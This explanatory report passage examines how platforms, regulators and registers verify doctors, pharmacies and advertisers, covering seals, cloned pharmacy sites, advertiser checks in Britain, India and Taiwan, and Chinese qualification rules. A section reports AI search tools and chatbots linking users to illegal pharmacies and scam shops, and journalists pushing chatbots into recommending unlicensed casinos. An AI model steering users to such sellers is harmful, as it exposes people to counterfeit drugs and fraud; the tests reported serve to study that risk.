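| YouTube's health panel | Yes | Partly, through the application and control of the channel | No | Partly: a licence in one of the listed professions |
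| LinkedIn's identity check | No | Yes, for the person's name | No | No |
| LinkedIn's workplace check | Indirect, if the employer checks licences | Partly | No | No |
| Bluesky username on a hospital's domain | Indirect, if the hospital checks licences | Yes, if the hospital assigns usernames carefully | No | No |
| Bluesky check from a medical board (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes, if the board confirms who owns the account | No | Partly |

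No mark in the table covers the message check, because each applies to an account and not to a particular post. The marks would also disappear when someone copied a video to another site, unless they were part of the video, in which case a forger could copy them too.

### What if the licensed doctor is wrong?

A licence-checked label could make a dangerous doctor more persuasive. If a platform had labelled the Ohio doctor who claimed that Covid-19 vaccines made people magnetic, the label would have shown her valid licence beside a false claim. Such doctors are few compared with the fake ones on YouTube, but they may do more harm per video, because a viewer who looks them up finds a real medical career.

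A platform can withdraw a label without waiting for a medical board to act. On YouTube, a channel needs a clean record to qualify for a label and can lose its eligibility at a later review. In September 2021 YouTube also removed the channel of Joseph Mercola, an osteopathic physician and prominent opponent of vaccines, under a new policy on vaccine misinformation. But a platform can change such policies at any time. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told the US Congress that people banned under Covid-19 rules it no longer used would have a chance to return.

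Withdrawing a label because its holder made false claims also changes what the remaining labels mean. This happened at Twitter in November 2017, after it verified Jason Kessler, who had organised a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The badge correctly confirmed his identity. After a public outcry, Twitter acknowledged that people read the badge as an endorsement and suspended new applications. It also removed badges from several accounts, including Kessler's, although their owners' identities hadn't changed. Removing badges for bad conduct gave people more reason to think that Twitter approved of everyone who still had one.

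A platform could avoid some of this confusion by treating the licence and the advice separately. It would keep the label for as long as the licence was valid, and word it narrowly, for example "licence confirmed with the Ohio medical board, March 2026". If a doctor posted dangerous claims, it would remove the videos or stop recommending them, but keep the label. Some viewers would still take the label as a sign of good advice. But if the platform removed it, the channel would look the same as one run by a good doctor who had never applied for a label.

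## What does the accreditation of online pharmacies show about seals of approval?

American online pharmacies have been able to earn an official seal of approval since 1999, yet most websites selling prescription drugs are still illegal. Few buyers know the seals, and criminals copy them. The lists of approved and rejected sites behind the seals seem to help more when search engines or banks check them before buyers reach the shop.

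### NABP's seal, blacklist and web domain

State boards that license pharmacies belong to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), as state medical boards belong to FSMB. NABP's first seal was called Verified Internet Pharmacy Practice Sites (VIPPS). To earn it, a pharmacy had to pass a review of its policies and an inspection of the premises where staff received and dispensed orders, according to NABP's *Internet Drug Outlet Identification Program Progress Report for State and Federal Regulators* (2015).

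NABP's accreditation programmes for online sellers now have other names. The criteria in NABP's *Accredited Digital Pharmacies* cover privacy, the security of prescription orders, quality assurance and access to a pharmacist. Few governments require accreditation. *Variation and gaps in online pharmacy regulation*, a review of the rules in 12 countries, found that Nevada requires the VIPPS programme, while California and Florida do not.

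Since 2008 NABP has also reviewed sites that never asked for its approval, and it publishes the failures as a "Not Recommended" list. It has now identified more than 40,000 failing sites, according to NABP's *Buy Safely*. A buyer can type a web address into NABP's search tool and learn whether the site is verified, not recommended or not yet reviewed. Some criminal networks run thousands of related websites, NABP warns, so a seller whose address is on the list can carry on under another one that has not yet been reviewed.

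NABP's third tool is the web domain .pharmacy. Only applicants approved by NABP can register an address ending in .pharmacy, whereas anyone can buy one ending in .com. The domain opened to general applicants on 3 June 2015. By the end of that month NABP had approved 327 names, and applicants had registered 103 of them.

LegitScript, the private company that coordinates YouTube's licence checks, also certifies online pharmacies. Its database sorts more than 80,000 of them into four classes, according to *A challenge for healthcare but just another opportunity for illegitimate online sellers*. "Legitimate" sites have passed certification, and "unverified" sites look eligible but have not gone through it. "Unapproved" sites have legal or safety problems, and "rogue" sites exist mainly to do something illegal, unsafe or misleading, such as selling prescription drugs to people without prescriptions.

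### A picture, a link and an address

The simplest seal is a picture that a criminal can copy from a real pharmacy's website in seconds, so buyers can't rely on it unless they check it somewhere else.

A logo is easier to check when it links to a register. Since July 2015, EU rules have required legal online pharmacies to display a common logo with the flag of the country where they are registered. Clicking it should open the pharmacy's entry on the national regulator's list, and the European Commission tells buyers to trust the logo only if it does.

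A forger can get round this by linking the logo to a fake copy of the regulator's website. A forger who has cloned a real pharmacy's website could link to that pharmacy's genuine entry. The buyer would then have to compare the web address in the entry with the one in the browser, which few people would think to do.

A restricted domain makes the web address itself the seal. Nobody can register a .pharmacy address without NABP's approval, and NABP says that the domain, unlike a logo, "cannot be faked or forged". But a criminal can register a lookalike, such as an address that starts with "smith.pharmacy" and ends in ".shop", and buyers have to know that only the ending counts. Criminals also hack legitimate websites to redirect visitors to illegal pharmacies. *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* (2024) cites research that found such redirections in search results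 in several European countries.

| Mark | What the buyer must do | How a criminal can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a seal | Recognise it, then check it elsewhere | Copy the picture |
| Logo that links to a register | Click on it, make sure the register is real and compare the web addresses | Link to a fake register, or to the real entry of a cloned pharmacy |
| Restricted domain | Know the domain and read the end of the address | Use a lookalike address or hack an approved site |

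### How many online pharmacies are illegal?

NABP estimates that nearly 95% of websites offering prescription-only drugs operate illegally. The US Trade Representative puts the share at 96% of about 35,000 online pharmacies worldwide, according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *US 'notorious markets' report warns of risks from online pharmacies*. The share has hardly changed in a decade. By June 2015 NABP had reviewed 11,015 sites and failed 10,588, or 96%. Another 257 looked legitimate from what reviewers could see online. Only 170 had NABP's accreditation or its approval as advertisers, and 63 of those were accredited under VIPPS or its veterinary equivalent.

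"Illegal" covers a wide range here. NABP judges sites by whether they may sell to American patients, so a pharmacy that is legal in Canada fails if it ships drugs to Ohio. Most of the failing sites, however, had the more basic fault of dispensing drugs without a valid prescription. The 2015 total also included sites that had since closed. If NABP still counts this way, its figure of 40,000 is a running total that includes closed sites.

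In 2015, about 4% of the sites NABP had reviewed were legitimate, but a site with a genuine NABP seal almost certainly was. Buyers could learn little from a missing seal, because 98% of the sites without approval failed, compared with 96% of all sites. Still, a buyer who refused to use any site without approval would have missed only 257 legitimate ones. The same rule would work badly on YouTube, where most real doctors probably have no label.

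Buyers do not pick sites at random, though. For *The Landscape of online pharmacies in Europe*, Palafox, Fittler and colleagues searched for six common medicines in 30 countries and examined the first 50 unpaid results each time. Of the 3,839 links to online pharmacies, 36% led to illegal sellers, far below 95%, presumably because search engines rank many legal shops higher.

The risk varied widely by country. Illegal links made up less than 5% of first-page results in Bulgaria, Portugal and Lithuania, but outnumbered legal ones by at least two to one in Greece, Croatia and Cyprus. Countries with the strictest rules on selling medicines online tended to have more illegal links. This may be because a ban removes legal pharmacies from the results but not illegal ones, which ignore it.

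### Do buyers look for the marks?

Persson, Troein and colleagues (2025), in *Using the advantages and avoiding the risks*, surveyed 6,006 Swedish adults between 2022 and 2024, about seven to nine years after the EU logo became compulsory, and found that 91% had not seen it before. Even among people who had bought medicines online in the past year, only 14% recognised it, compared with 3% of those who had not. About 90% of all respondents said it was important that Swedish authorities had approved the medicines they bought online, but 51% of the online buyers had not checked for this approval.

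The logo may be somewhat better known elsewhere. *The benefits of online access to prescription medicines* reports that 77% of European respondents were unaware of it. According to Copenhagen Economics' *Unlocking the benefits of online access to prescription medicines across the EU*, an alliance that campaigns for safe online pharmacies commissioned the survey of 5,000 consumers in five countries, including Sweden.

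Looking for a mark doesn't necessarily help. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study in which Italian and Spanish consumers saw a mix of legal and illegal medicine advertisements. Whether a health ministry label was missing influenced them most. They correctly classified 63% of the legal advertisements, but only 43% of the illegal ones in Italy and 42% in Spain. If "legal" and "illegal" were the only possible answers, they accepted about 57% of the illegal advertisements, nearly the same share as of the legal ones.

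### Cloned pharmacies in Britain

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which registers pharmacies in Great Britain, dropped its voluntary logo in January 2026. An earlier version had linked to the register (Digital Health, *New Internet Pharmacy Logo unveiled*). A missing logo was never good evidence that a pharmacy was unregistered. *Online availability of antibiotics from within the UK* examined websites in 2023 and found that all were properly registered, but not all displayed the logo. The logo later became an unreliable sign of registration too, because criminals copied it onto fake pharmacy sites, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal (2026).

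Three months later, one in ten online pharmacies surveyed by the National Pharmacy Association (NPA), a trade body, said criminals had cloned their website or social media accounts in the past year. The survey covered 100 online pharmacies between 26 March and 6 April, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Criminals cloned one in ten online pharmacy websites in past year* (2026). LBC reports that this was about a quarter of the country's online pharmacies.

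The National Pharmacy Association's *One in 10 online pharmacies have websites or social media cloned* (2026) reports that some illegal sellers had copied the logos of the GPhC and of the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator. One pharmacy discovered its clone only when a patient contacted it about a counterfeit Mounjaro weight-loss pen. The patient had paid a quarter of the market price and felt no effect.

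Criminals also copy real GPhC registration numbers and use AI-generated content to make the clones convincing, according to Independent Pharmacist. A buyer who looks up such a number will find a genuine pharmacy, but the website they are using belongs to someone else. Similarly, a patient who looked up the Auckland eye surgeon would have found a genuine surgeon. It is safer to find the pharmacy in the register first and get its web address or phone number from there.

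The survey also found that 96% of pharmacies were dissatisfied with how social media companies had responded to their reports, and 92% were dissatisfied with the medicines regulator. The 96% must include pharmacies that had complained about other things, such as stolen videos or open sales of unlicensed drugs, because only about ten had clones and no whole number out of ten comes to 96%. The figure measures dissatisfaction, not how many fakes the platforms left up. The NPA's members also have a commercial interest, because they lose business to these sellers. Even so, the result fits the Liverpool case, in which deepfakes of a doctor stayed on TikTok for weeks.

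The NPA wants the government to introduce a protected .pharmacy domain and bring back the official list and logos that Britain had before Brexit. British sellers stopped needing the EU logo when Britain left the EU's system, as Pharmacy Magazine's *MHRA considering revision of medicines distance selling logo* explains. The domain is the better part of the proposal, since the GPhC has just abandoned a logo because criminals could copy it. But NABP already controls .pharmacy, so the government would have to work with NABP or create an equivalent under .uk.

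Buyers may learn less than they expect from even a genuine registration. The GPhC aims to inspect new online pharmacies within six months, but it missed that target for 30 of the 68 that registered between January and July 2025. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Almost half of online pharmacies not inspected within six months of registration* reports that inspectors reached 20 of the 30 within 11 months, while ten were still waiting. The GPhC had reasonable explanations for many of the delays. Some pharmacies had hardly begun trading, so there was little to inspect, and others had only moved premises. But a buyer who finds a pharmacy in the register must check for an inspection report to learn whether anyone has visited it.

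Registered pharmacies can also be careless. In January 2026 the GPhC was taking action against several that had prescribed weight-loss injections without full checks. ITV News had found people of healthy weight using AI to fake their size, according to Chemist and Druggist's *GPhC act after online pharmacies accept AI images for GLP-1s*. Even a perfect seal would have marked those pharmacies as genuine, because they were registered.

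### Leaving the check to search engines and banks

After dropping its logo, the GPhC launched a campaign in July 2026 that asks buyers to check its register themselves (*GPhC launches campaign on risk of fake online pharmacies*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026). The journal objected in an editorial that this puts the burden on patients, who may be vulnerable, short of money and in a hurry. The Swedish survey suggests that many will not check. A search engine or a card company could instead check a seller once for all its users.

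In 2011 Google paid $500 million to settle US Justice Department charges over advertisements for illegitimate pharmacies. It has since required pharmacy advertisers to be accredited and worked with LegitScript to remove illegal ones, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Some countries now require similar checks on financial advertisers. *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* describes Google's screening of paid advertisements as effective and the unpaid results as "seemingly uncontrolled". If that is right, Google kept illegal pharmacies out of its advertisements but still listed them in its unpaid results. However, the study did not count advertisements, so the comparison rests on its researchers' judgement rather than on measurement.

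The evidence on payments is older but more direct. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails, including medicines, and traced the payments. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and replica goods in their study. A seller can replace a web address in minutes, but finding another bank takes far longer. In a 2012 follow-up, Damon McCoy and colleagues found that persistent complaints to the card networks got sellers' merchant accounts closed, and that many sellers struggled to replace them.

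Sellers have since found other ways to take money, and NABP now lists accepting only cryptocurrency or peer-to-peer payments as a warning sign. These methods probably deter some buyers, but not those determined to get a drug. At a parliamentary meeting in June 2026, the Patients Association discussed research showing that difficulty getting care is the main reason people turn to unregulated sellers. At the same meeting, the GPhC asked payment providers to block illegal sellers, and search engines and social media companies to prioritise registered pharmacies (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Social media companies must prioritise registered pharmacies to protect patients, says regulator* (2026)). The GPhC followed up with a report in September (Bone's *Search engines could prioritise GB-registered pharmacies to tackle online fakes* (2026)).

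Mistakes in a list become more serious when companies enforce it. A legal pharmacy that NABP wrongly marks as "Not Recommended" might lose a few cautious customers. If Google and the pharmacy's bank also acted on the list, the pharmacy could lose nearly all its customers. NABP's appeals process would then need to work quickly.

### AI search tools and illegal pharmacies

AI search can undo much of this work by recommending illegal pharmacies directly. *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* tested Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's experimental AI search in July 2023 by asking where to buy six medicines online, using both brand and generic names. The tools supplied 262 links in total, and 19% of Bing Chat's and 13% of Google's led to illegal pharmacies.

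The errors followed no obvious pattern. For ordinary prescription drugs, 24% of Bing Chat's links led to illegal sellers, compared with 6% of Google's. For controlled drugs, the figures were 7% for Bing Chat and 27% for Google. Half of Google's 20 links for the anxiety drug alprazolam, searched under that name and as Xanax, led to illegal sellers. When the researchers asked Bing Chat for fentanyl, it refused, warned them about addiction and offered help finding treatment, but the first link under its answer led to an illegal pharmacy.

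The researchers classified the sites by looking them up in the NABP and LegitScript databases. Microsoft and Google could have done the same before showing the links. This check would have missed illegal sites that neither organisation had reviewed, unless the tools recommended only approved pharmacies. That stricter rule seems right for a question about where to buy a prescription drug, because the user needs only one good pharmacy.

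Both tools have changed greatly since 2023, so these percentages don't describe today's chatbots. But chatbots still send shoppers to risky sites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test of questions about 151 retail brands, in which risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of those answers recommended the risky site, and only 9% warned the shopper away. Official lists alone don't seem to solve the problem either. Britain licenses gambling companies, yet journalists could push five leading chatbots into recommending unlicensed casinos (eWEEK, *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*, 2026).

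### From pharmacies to doctors

An online pharmacy is much easier to mark as approved than a doctor is. It usually sells from one website, so a regulator can list that site's address in a register and anyone can check the address against the list. A doctor may speak on YouTube, TikTok, a podcast and a hospital's Facebook page, and strangers may repost the clips anywhere. A medical board could give each doctor an address under a domain it controlled, which she could use as her Bluesky username, but most platforms don't accept domains as usernames.

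Inspection also becomes harder as the numbers grow. If 100 pharmacies are a quarter of Britain's total, the GPhC has about 400 to inspect, and it still falls behind with the new ones. FSMB's file covers more than 1.2 million American doctors and physician assistants. A board could not examine all their accounts the way NABP examines a pharmacy, but software could compare the accounts with a register if each doctor had listed theirs there.

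Banks and advertising companies have less power over fake experts than over fake pharmacies. Selling prescription drugs requires a licence, so a bank can refuse any seller without one. The invented doctors in the diet-app advertisements were promoting a product that anyone may sell. A bank or platform would have to establish that the advertisement was deceptive, which takes more work than checking a list of licensed sellers.

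When a fake doctor is selling a prescription drug, though, the buyer may not need to identify the doctor. NABP advises people who see deepfake advertisements to check the pharmacy and "not just the ad". An accredited pharmacy will ask for a prescription, so someone qualified to prescribe has to decide whether the patient should take the drug.

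## Do compulsory checks on advertisers reduce fraud, and what would checking everyone cost?

Compulsory checks reduce fraudulent advertising, though probably by less than government figures suggest, and some of the fraud moves to countries that don't require checks. The evidence comes mainly from finance, where Google and Meta check some advertisers against a regulator's register. Checking every American doctor and nurse in a similar way would cost a large platform little compared with its revenue, but even a small error rate would shut out tens of thousands of real professionals.

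### Britain: matching a firm to its register entry

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British financial firms and keeps a public register of those it has authorised. Since 30 August 2021, Google has required financial advertisers in the UK to show that they are on this register, according to Which?'s *Google tightens rules to stamp out scam ads* (2021). Google (2021) told a parliamentary committee in a letter that it would confirm an advertiser's entry and then issue a certificate allowing the advertiser to run ads. Google already had a similar rule for pharmacies.

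Google's *Financial Services Verification* requires an advertiser's name and registration number to match the FCA's records exactly. A fraudster could copy both from the public register, so Google (2023) announced in July 2023 that, from September, someone with an email address at the registered firm's own domain would also have to join the advertising account. If the firm uses a public service such as Gmail, the address must be identical to the one the FCA holds. The name and number are used to check that the firm is licensed, and the email address is a basic check that the advertiser belongs to that firm.

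Some advertisers don't need their own FCA authorisation. An authorised firm can vouch for resellers and marketing agencies whose advertisements it approves. Government bodies are exempt, as are businesses, such as shopping sites, that have another good reason to reach people looking for financial services. Accounts on two of Google's other advertising systems, Authorized Buyers and Display & Video 360, don't need to verify for now.

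The rule had more gaps at first. MoneySavingExpert (2021) reported that it didn't treat gambling or credit repair as financial services, and that it left debt services and cryptocurrencies to separate checks. Google later extended the FCA requirement to debt services and began enforcing it in January 2023, according to its *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK*.

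Reports of scam advertisements declined after the 2021 policy, according to Search Engine Land's *Google financial services verification policies now rolled out in the UK*. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the policy reduced fraud, because people don't report every scam and there seems to be no independent measurement of the decline.

### India: using the regulator's contact details

In March 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, told the investment firms and advisers on its register to sign up with Google and Meta before advertising there, using the email address and mobile number they have registered with SEBI. An impostor who copies an adviser's name and registration number would therefore also need access to the adviser's email or phone. Medical boards could offer platforms the same test, since they presumably hold contact details for the doctors whose licences they renew.

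Meta began applying the rule that summer. Advertisers must display their SEBI registration number, and Meta asks them to verify who benefits from each advertisement and who pays for it, according to Rediff's *Meta To Use Sebi's Filter To Weed Out Unregulated Advisors* (2025). The rule also covers campaigns that start abroad but target Indian users.

The basic weakness of SEBI's order is that it binds only the firms SEBI already regulates. A fraudster selling a fake trading course isn't one of them, so the check works only if platforms reject investment advertisements from everyone else. In November, SEBI (2025) was still urging platforms to "immediately prioritize and fast-track" a process that would let only registered firms advertise investments. It also wanted app stores to label genuine trading apps. There appear to be no public counts of scam advertisements in India before and after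 the change.

### Taiwan: checking who is paying

Taiwan's law mainly requires platforms to check advertisers' identities rather than their licences. Since 1 January 2025, large platforms have had to verify and display who published and who funded every advertisement. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that platforms can verify identities with digital signatures, one-time passcodes or a comparison with a bank account, and should use stronger methods for riskier advertisers.

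Smaller platforms are exempt. The first list of regulated companies contained only Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE. These companies must remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it, and may have to compensate victims if they don't. They must also label advertisements that contain a deepfake of a person.

Detected high-risk investment advertisements then fell from a peak of 77,484 a week in 2024 to about 388 a week in June 2026, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Advertisements impersonating someone fell from 38,139 a week to about 670.

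These falls of 99% and 98% are large, but the ministry compares the worst week with an average one, and verification was only one of several changes. Taiwan also opened a portal where people could report scams and began scanning advertisements with AI. The ministry told the Taipei Times (2025) that the scanning had cut fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000. By then, the new law had been in force for about five months, so the effects of the law and the scanning are hard to separate.

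The law also hasn't ended the problem. In August 2026 Taiwan fined Meta NT$10 million (about $345,000) in a single day, half over the labelling of deepfakes and half over its handling of scam advertisements. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported web addresses within 24 hours, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

### What Meta measured

Meta tested advertiser verification in the places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Scam advertisements there fell immediately by as much as 29%, according to internal documents that Reuters described in December 2025 (republished by Carrier Management, 2025).

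This figure is a better guide than the ministry's to the effect of verification alone, though the two measure slightly different things. A 29% cut from Taiwan's peak would have left about 55,000 high-risk investment advertisements a week, but the number fell to 388. If Meta's result applies to those advertisements, something other than verification caused most of the fall.

Verification may have had a modest effect partly because advertisers who pass it also break the rules. Before the law, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one rule against false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of this material as those who had submitted their details. If this comparison is of total amounts, about a third of the material came from advertisers who had submitted their details.

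Some of the fraud also moved elsewhere. Many scammers choose several countries when they place an advertisement. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted", and that the harm would be too. The 29% figure therefore overstates the worldwide reduction. A rule against fake doctors in one country could also shift their advertisements to others.

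Meta could have introduced advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks, according to the documents. It estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. A 4.8% loss would be about $7.9 billion on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A company that verifies advertisers for Google had quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

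Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. He denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation. He said user reports of scams had halved in a year and 70% of revenue now came from verified advertisers. He also said Meta had turned down Google's supplier because its process took too long, regardless of price.

Stone's point about other tools fits the Taiwanese figures, but the documents also give a reason to be careful with scam counts. Meta learned that Japanese regulators were judging it by searching its public ad library. Its staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, until on some days they found none. Stone said this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, which is a real benefit. Still, it would make the library look cleaner than the rest of the site.

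Governments have since put more pressure on Meta. In August 2026 Meta brought advertisement verification to Poland after a request for a €250 million fine, according to iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026). On 3 December the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, including AI-made ones impersonating public figures. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta rejected the finding and said it already used verification and had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

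The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, or about $12 billion. Meta's highest estimate of the first-year cost of verifying advertisers everywhere was lower, at $9.9 billion.

### Ways round the checks

A criminal who takes over a verified advertiser's account also gets its verified status, as hackers did with famous Twitter accounts in 2020. Google may ask an advertiser to verify again after a change such as new payment details. That would catch some thieves, but not one who pays for ads with the owner's existing payment details.

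Renting a verified account is harder to detect because the owner cooperates. A verified business could let a stranger advertise through its account for a fee, and would still pass if the platform repeated its identity check. Verifying the payer as well, as Taiwan requires, makes this riskier unless the owner pays the bill and the stranger repays them privately. Agencies may be another weak point, because Google lets a certified advertiser apply to extend its certification to other accounts it manages, and a careless agency could bring in a dishonest client.

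Firms that copy an authorised firm's name and number should now fail Google's email test in Britain. But the test can't protect people once they leave Google. Which?'s *Browser beware* describes a victim, Hannah, who was dealing with someone using the name of a real employee of the insurer Aviva. She looked up the name on LinkedIn and Aviva's website and found the real employee on both. Her bank refunded her in full, partly because she had been so careful.

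A scammer can also avoid a financial check by not appearing to sell anything financial. Advertisements with fake phone numbers for the payments company Revolut appeared three times in one year, and Which? suspected that Google hadn't classed the people behind them as financial advertisers. Google's current rule makes this harder by covering anyone who targets British users looking for financial services.

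Some scammers pass the identity check, as Which?'s *Scammer bypasses Google search as verified advertiser* reports. The companies behind the Kilo advertisements were real businesses, so they could probably have passed one too. Verification would have shown viewers who was paying, but not that the doctors were invented. A platform would also need a reason to search the medical registers. It can recognise a financial advertisement by its product, but for a diet app it would have to look for the claim that a doctor recommends it.

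### Why ordinary posts are different

An advertiser is already the platform's customer and has a billing account, and the platform can hold back an advertisement until the check is complete. A two-day delay is annoying for a business but rarely serious. An advertiser who spends $1,000 would also hardly notice an extra $20 fee.

Someone who writes an ordinary post pays nothing and expects it to appear at once. The platform may know only their email address and a name they typed in. Most people who post don't claim a profession, so the platform would first have to find those who do, including people who put "Dr" in a username but never mention a licence.

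Advertising rules therefore miss much of the problem. The "thermometer leg" deepfake spread through an ordinary TikTok account. In a 2026 survey of scams in Taiwan by GASA, an international anti-scam alliance, 65% of scam attempts took place on platforms with private messaging, while 23% involved digital advertisements. Scammers in Taiwan have also used ordinary posts offering cheap or free concert tickets. Some may have switched because advertising became harder, although the survey can't show that.

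In 2026, Facebook began offering ordinary users a free "Facebook Verified" badge, which is voluntary, like YouTube's label for doctors. In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) take the free badge as evidence that platforms can afford to verify users without charging them. They also think the badge falls short of what users need, and want Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to set standards for such schemes.

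### The price of checking every doctor and nurse

An American platform that checked every doctor and nurse, whether or not they advertise, would have to check about 6.2 million people. That total combines the roughly 1.2 million doctors and physician assistants in FSMB's file with an assumed five million nurses.

The other inputs are also partly assumptions. A licence query costs $2 in this example. The platform repeats it four times a year, which is how often Taiwan's draft rules would require platforms to re-check the information in advertisements, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. Identity proofing costs $20, the lowest price quoted to Meta for an advertiser. The platform wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants. All of those rejected appeal, and each appeal costs $50 in staff time.

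| Item | Calculation | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Licence queries | 6.2 million people × 4 queries × $2 | $49.6 million |
| Identity proofing | 6.2 million people × $20 | $124 million |
| Appeals | 62,000 people × $50 | $3.1 million |
| Total | | $176.7 million |

Adding identity proofing and appeals makes the scheme about three and a half times as expensive as the licence queries alone. The cost would fall after the first year. If newcomers made up 5% of the total, identity proofing would cost $6.2 million a year, and the licence queries would become the largest item. The queries would cost less if the platform could use the free Nursys alerts that employers receive, because it would then pay only for the doctors' queries, at $9.6 million a year.

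The first-year total is about 0.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. A company of that size could afford it even if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of five, but a small health forum could not. If ten platforms each ran their own checks, they would pay ten times for the same information, and each doctor would have to show her passport ten times.

### How many real professionals would fail?

A false rejection rate of 1% among 6.2 million honest applicants would mean refusing 62,000 real professionals, about 12,000 of them doctors or physician assistants. Some would be refused because they had changed their names, and others because they had moved to a state whose records were out of date.

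Suppose 100,000 impostors also applied, and the platform caught 90% of them. It would reject 90,000 impostors and 62,000 professionals, so about 41% of those rejected would be real professionals. If all the rejected impostors appealed as well, the cost of appeals would rise from $3.1 million to $7.6 million.

Repeated checks add more errors. If each quarterly check independently had the same 1% error rate, a nurse's chance of failing at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A platform could avoid most wrongful suspensions by looking again after a failed re-check instead of suspending the account automatically.

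Platforms can reduce false rejections by letting more doubtful cases through, as Meta does with advertisers. Horwitz and Tham report for Reuters that Meta bans advertisers only when its software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charges likely scammers more when the estimate is lower. If the software's estimates are accurate, 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90% would include 900 frauds and 100 honest businesses. Banning them all would stop the frauds but also reject the honest businesses. Under its policy, Meta keeps all 1,000 and earns more from each advertisement.

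An appeals system also has to handle many mistakes at once. In June 2026 Meta promised to find and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended in Taiwan, and it had restored nearly 90% of them by the afternoon of the government's announcement, according to Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026). If appeals restored the accounts of 90% of the 62,000 professionals in the example, 6,200 would still be waiting.

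How much that matters depends on what a refusal stops someone from doing. A nurse who is wrongly refused a label can still post, and her followers may never notice. If the law let only verified professionals discuss health online, the same mistake would bar her from doing so until someone answered her appeal.

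## What happened when China required platforms to check qualifications, and could other countries do the same?

Since 2022, China has required livestreaming platforms to check the qualifications of people who talk about medicine, law, finance or education, and later rules extended the checks to other accounts. One platform withdrew thousands of badges in 2026, but no one seems to have published measurements of whether viewers now see fewer fake experts. The United States couldn't easily copy these rules, because its constitution protects unlicensed people who discuss such subjects. It has much more freedom to punish people who falsely claim a licence.

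### The October 2025 law that did not exist

In late October 2025, news outlets and social media users in many countries reported that China had just passed a law requiring influencers to prove their qualifications. *No new Chinese law on influencers; livestream regulations took effect in 2022*, a fact-check by Annie Lab at the University of Hong Kong, found no record of such a law in documents from the national legislature or the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Some reports said influencers needed a university degree, while others said a licence, a training certificate or government certification would do. Most said the law took effect on 25 October, and some mentioned fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

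The reports had mixed up several real rules. The qualification requirement comes from Article 13 of a code for livestreamers that two other government bodies issued in June 2022. South China Morning Post's *China bans over 30 live-streaming behaviours* covered it at the time. The code requires professional qualifications, not degrees. The 100,000-yuan fines come from an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, and Annie Lab found no evident link between that law and the code. A separate notice on health content, from August 2025, may have added to the confusion, because many accounts would have reached its deadline that autumn.

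Times Higher Education's *Influencers told to prove credentials in 'rare win for expertise'* (2025) described a "new law" on 31 October. Nine months later, Bajarin's opinion article *China Has Moved to Regulate Expertise Online* (2026) made the same mistake, dating the rules to late 2025. It also said that unverified accounts had received fines, but the 2022 code doesn't set any fines for a missing qualification. Its penalties for serious or repeated breaches are broadcasting bans and a place on a blacklist or warning list. When the regulator announced its latest campaign in September 2026, it threatened to ban accounts and again didn't mention fines.

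### What the rules require

The 2022 code covers livestreamers and hosts of online audio and video programmes, not everyone who posts. Article 13 requires them to have relevant professional qualifications for content that demands a high level of expertise. Platforms must check the documents and keep a record of them, but the authorities haven't set a common standard of proof.

In July 2023 the regulator issued a notice on "self-media", the Chinese term for accounts that the government neither runs nor approves. The notice required platforms to review accounts on finance, education, health care and justice more strictly, and to show the owner's qualifications on the account's homepage (Cao, 2023, *Self-media accounts rule announced*). The platforms bear the main responsibility for these reviews (Caixin, 2023, *China Strengthens Rules for ‘Self’ Media*).

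The August 2025 notice, from four government agencies, is stricter but covers only health. People who publish health education must work at a medical institution, a medical school or a pharmaceutical research institute, and platforms must verify a medical licence or proof of employment, according to China Daily's *China steps up supervision over online health science popularization* (2025). Existing accounts have two months to comply once the platform notifies them, and new accounts can't publish health content until they pass the check. Creators must also give their sources and label AI-generated material, and they may not advertise medical services, drugs, devices or health foods.

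The state news agency Xinhua (2025) lists other practices that platforms must remove, such as posing as a doctor, using AI to produce near-identical medical posts, and urging people to refuse treatment in order to sell them supplements. The advertising ban could hurt fake doctors as much as the qualification check does, because most of them are selling something.

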